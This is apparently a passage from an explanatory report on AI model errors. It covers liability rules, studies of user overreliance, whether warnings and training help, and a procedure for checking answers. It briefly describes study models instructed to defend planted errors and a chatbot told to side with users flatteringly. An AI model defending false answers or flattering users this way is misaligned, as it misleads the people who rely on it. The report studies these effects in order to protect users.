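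The confidence threshold helps to show what each side gets right. Suppose a right answer is worth €10 to a user, a wrong one costs them €90, and the company earns €1 per answer. Answering benefits the user on average when the assistant is more than 90% likely to be right. A company that considers only its own income would choose different thresholds under different rules:

| Rule | The company answers when its confidence is above | Who bears the loss from a wrong answer |
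|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0% | The user |
| Liable for every wrong answer, and every user claims | 98.9% | The company |
| Liable for every wrong answer, but 1 user in 50 claims | 44% | Mostly the user |
| Liable only for answers given below 90% confidence, and every user claims | 90% | The user, for answers above 90% |

Without liability, the company answers everything. With full liability, it withholds answers between 90% and 98.9% confidence that would have helped users, because it pays for the mistakes but gets little of the benefit. This is the developers' strongest argument against full liability, but it is weakened by how few people claim. Moffatt waited 15 months for $812, and most people would have given up. If only one user in 50 claims, even strict liability leaves the company answering far too often. A real company also has its reputation to protect, so it would be more careful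 than in this calculation.

In theory, a negligence rule leads the company to choose the right threshold. To apply it, a court would need to know how confident the assistant was and how well that confidence matched its accuracy, which a developer can show only if it has measured both. The user would also bear the loss when a careful assistant was wrong.

A duty to correct errors after a complaint is cheaper to meet, and it suits false statements about people and companies, since an assistant may repeat such statements to many users. It would not have helped Caldass and Cid, who learned at the airport that they were missing a travel authorisation.

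## Teaching users the limits and how to check an answer

Few users recover their losses from a wrong answer, so it is better to catch the error before acting on it. To do that, users need to know that fluent writing is no sign that an answer is true, that rare and specific details are the most likely to be wrong, and that an assistant's stated confidence is weak evidence that it is right. Asking the assistant again is not an independent check, because it can repeat the same error.

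### What users believe and how often they check

Most users already have some doubts. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust in language models. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. Losing trust doesn't necessarily change what people do. One participant had become "a bit suspicious" but used ChatGPT as much as before.

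People also tend to accept that checking a chatbot's answers is their job. In an April 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 89.5% considered it fully or mostly their own responsibility, but only 29.9% checked regularly, 34.6% sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,127 US adults from the same month, in which 78.5% had made a real-life decision based on information from AI but only 17% consistently checked the answers.

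Both figures for checking are far above the 1.4% who always verified answers in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Part of the gap must come from the wording, because "regularly" is a much easier standard than "always". The two newer surveys also come from companies with services to promote. Even by the highest figure, seven in ten users don't check regularly.

### What overreliance looks like during a conversation

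People may describe their habits inaccurately, so some researchers record their behaviour instead. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people working with GPT-4, after planting plausible errors in its answers. Participants ranked survival items for someone stranded on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. Their overreliance score depended on how much the planted errors affected their finished work.

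Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and five patterns were associated with high or low overreliance.

| Activity | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting text (trip) | 1–3 times a minute, sometimes with edits | 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Starting work (summary and trip) | Read the task carefully first | Pattern absent |
| Using the answer (ranking) | Read it, then ranked the items alone | Went back to it for each item |
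| Editing (summary) | Changed particular words and sentences | Moved large blocks of text |
| Doubting (ranking) | Pattern absent | Paused, questioned the assistant, then accepted its answer |

The nine doubters noticed that something was wrong and asked sensible questions, such as whether the moon has any air. But they asked the assistant that had made the error, and one reported that "it convinced me". The researchers had told the model to defend its errors, so an ordinary assistant would probably back down more often. Even then, backing down isn't good evidence that the first answer was wrong, since the assistant may just be agreeing with the user.

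These are correlations, and the time limit may have pushed people into copying answers they would otherwise have read. They still suggest teaching users to work out what the task requires before asking and to check any doubts against another source.

Experience with an assistant doesn't teach people when to doubt it unless they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%.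 Participants generally trusted the adviser from the start and became more cautious only when they saw that it was wrong.

The two-option questions were so hard that people in a pilot group got only 47% right, so participants could seldom spot a bad argument unaided. Users of personal assistants often can't either. Some discover the error later, as when a traveller is refused boarding, but someone who takes an unnecessary supplement for a year may never find out that the answer was wrong.

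Trying harder to be accurate helps users only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. Paying the AI users for accuracy raised their score to 16%, still well below the 27% without AI.

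### Doubting, checking and relying

A traveller might doubt an answer about visas but book the flight without checking it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these steps in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June review of 18 studies: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They focus on advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant, but they found few studies of these and drew mostly on related settings.

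All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. This makes it hard to tell why a warning doesn't reduce reliance. People may never have doubted the answer, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error. A stronger warning would help only in the first case. In the second, people need an easier way to check, and in the third they need a better source or more knowledge of what to look for.

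General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citations did better, presumably because they make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues also think that telling people where a system tends to fail is promising. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. None of the 18 studies compared topics, so nobody yet knows whether users are naturally more careful with, say, a drug dose than a film title.

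### Whether general warnings help

A useful warning should make people reject more wrong answers without making them reject right ones. The best evidence that a warning can do this comes from Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They showed each of 419 US adults 18 answers, of which six were true, six had subtle errors and six had obvious errors. Half the participants also saw a warning that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

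The notice raised detection of subtle errors from 25.3% to 31.8% and of obvious errors from 48.4% to 57.4%, while ratings of true answers hardly changed. So the notice helped people tell true answers from false ones, but they still missed about two-thirds of the subtle errors and were no less likely to "like" or share false answers. Participants also had to rate each answer's accuracy, which people don't normally do while trying to get something done.

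*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) tested a warning on an assistant that answered from documents. When the answers contained many errors, people with a standard warning got 69% of questions right, compared with 56% without one. When there were no errors, the warning group scored 97% and the other group 100%.

Other trials found little or no effect on decisions. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because the students gave the advice only half the weight that people usually give an adviser, which left little excess trust for the warning to remove. Both diagnoses were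 also plausible in every case, so the trial couldn't show whether the warning helped students recognise a wrong one.

Warnings can also change what people think of an assistant without changing how much it influences them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The researchers warn of a "false sense of protection". They tested warnings about flattery, and leave open whether warnings about hallucinations have the same limitation.

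Urging people to be sceptical may do harm. It tended to worsen performance in shape-classification experiments described by the German research centre TRR 318. In a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally got no better at relying on right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

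These results suggest that a general warning has a small effect when people are already judging accuracy and an even smaller one when they are making a decision. The trials by Nahar, Kıyak and Ibrahim kept the warning on screen while people used the answers, so they don't show whether anyone remembers it afterwards. Developers have little reason to remove the warning, but they shouldn't rely on it.

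### Whether training helps

Short training can also fail to reduce over-reliance on wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian school students a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it, with screenshots of its errors. A control group read only a brief introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong.

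| Group | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Text with examples of errors | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The students who read the text became more suspicious of everything. If it had made them better at telling correct advice from incorrect, the difference in how they treated the two would have grown. Only their greater rejection of correct advice was statistically significant, and with 36 students the results are far from conclusive. They also spent only about four minutes reading the text, and it gave them no practice in finding errors.

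Longer, practical teaching did better in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026). In a two-hour workshop, French pupils aged 13 to 15 practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the reply and following up. Two days later, they and a control group solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these left out necessary information.

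The workshop group accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% in the control group. The groups did not differ reliably on complete questions, so the workshop pupils had not just become suspicious of every question. After using an incomplete question, they followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were also better at judging whether the answers were correct. However, the 116 pupils took part as whole classes and were not randomly assigned, and another 27 who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

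Teaching people which questions to ask may be easier than teaching them to spot bad answers. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT riskier health questions, without affecting their willingness to ask less risky ones. The trial measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they do when they are worried.

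Even substantial training doesn't always stop AI errors from misleading people. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received error-free ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how they would have done. Knowing more about AI can also make people overconfident. In a study summarised in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did.

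There is little evidence on how long any benefit lasts. The longest delay in these training experiments is two days, in the French study. Using a helpful assistant doesn't seem to teach people to tell true from false information themselves. Over four weeks in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), AI support raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they had it, but they were no better on their own.

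The most promising approach is probably to have learners practice on an assistant's actual mistakes, judging each answer and then seeing whether they were right. This would combine the feedback that worked for Jones and colleagues with the practice that worked in the French classrooms, but it still needs testing over months.

### A procedure for checking an answer

Users can follow a checking procedure even if they can't sense which answers are wrong. Suppose an assistant has told a traveller that they don't need a visa, and the traveller is about to buy a non-refundable ticket.

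1. **Pick the claims that the decision rests on.** Here these are that the traveller needs no visa and no other document to board. The assistant's remarks about the weather can go unchecked. It helps to phrase the question as "What do I need to board?", because a true answer about visas can leave out an online travel authorisation.
2. **Open the source.** Illingworth asks the assistant for the title, author, year and link behind each claim, the exact sentence that supports it, and a note of anything it can't source. The assistant can invent the sentence as well as the source, so its reply only gives the user something to open. If there is no link, the traveller can go straight to the destination government's website.
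3. **Confirm that the source says so.** The page has to cover the traveller's nationality, purpose, length of stay and date of travel. Missing conditions are a common problem. In one comparison that Illingworth cites, AI summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries to contain broad generalisations.
4. **Consult a second, independent source.** The airline's document requirements or the embassy would do. A travel blog that copied the government page adds nothing, and a second assistant may have read the same blog.
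5. **Ask a professional where an error cannot be undone.** A pharmacist can check a combination of medicines before someone takes them, and a lawyer can check a deadline before it passes. For a traveller with a complicated immigration history, a lawyer may also be worth the fee.

Few answers need all five steps. A restaurant tip usually needs none, and many factual questions need only the first three.

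### What a check is worth

The value of a check is the chance of an error, multiplied by the loss it would cause and the share of errors that the check catches. If the visa advice has a 5% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost $600 and the official page exposes 90% of errors, the check is worth

0.05 × $600 × 0.90 = $27

This assumes that the traveller finds the error in time and can correct it at no cost. If they value their time at $30 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $5, so the check is worthwhile. If the mistake could cost only $10, the check would be worth 45 cents, which is less than the $5 of time it takes.

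Asking the assistant again takes seconds but catches fewer errors than reading the official page. If it caught 30% of them, it would cut the expected loss by $9 to $21, while reading the official page would cut it to $3. After the official page, a second source that caught 90% of the remaining errors would save only another $2.70 on average, less than ten minutes of the traveller's time is worth. For a $6,000 family holiday, it would save $27.

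### Who should carry the burden

One objection to this advice is that it makes users do the developers' work. Developers know far more than users do about how their products fail, and they can correct an error once for everyone. If a million people each spend two minutes checking the same visa rule, they spend more than 33,000 hours on something one employee could have looked up. The work of checking also falls most heavily on the people least prepared for it, since research cited by Blanchard and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

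The experiments on warnings and training strengthen this objection. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, trained 60 people to write better prompts for a ranking task. The assistant then copied fewer of their mistakes, but this didn't eliminate the problem. The researchers call for changes to the systems themselves. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that making risky content visible and easy to check is likely to matter more than warning that errors are possible. They add that the organisation posting the disclaimer often also advertises the tool as reliable.

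One reply is that developers can't do all the checking. An assistant may have no information that the user holds two passports or is about to spend $600, and an answer that is harmless to a curious reader can be expensive for a traveller. A second is that checking protects the user whoever is to blame. If opening the official page is worth $27 to a traveller, it is still worth that even if a court would later hold the company responsible.

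Both replies justify asking users to check a few important claims, but the developer is still responsible for preventing errors it could find itself. In a fair division of the work, the developer would test the assistant, keep its sources current and place the supporting passage beside each important claim. The user would then confirm that the passage fits their circumstances.

Illingworth raises the second objection, that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. The results from Jones and colleagues give this some support, because people became more cautious only after seeing mistakes. But none of these studies followed the same users while their assistant improved.

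People could reasonably check somewhat less as assistants become more accurate. If the chance of wrong visa advice fell from 5% to 0.5%, the check would be worth $2.70, and the traveller could skip ten minutes of reading. But people may judge the risk of an error on an obscure visa rule by the assistant's record on easy questions. A habit based on the stakes, such as always opening the official visa page before paying for a flight, doesn't depend on having seen a recent mistake.

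Developers can also make checking faster by having the assistant show the relevant passage. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, a ten-minute check of the $600 ticket is worthwhile only if the advice is wrong more than about 0.9% of the time. If showing the passage cuts the check to one minute, the threshold falls to about 0.09%.
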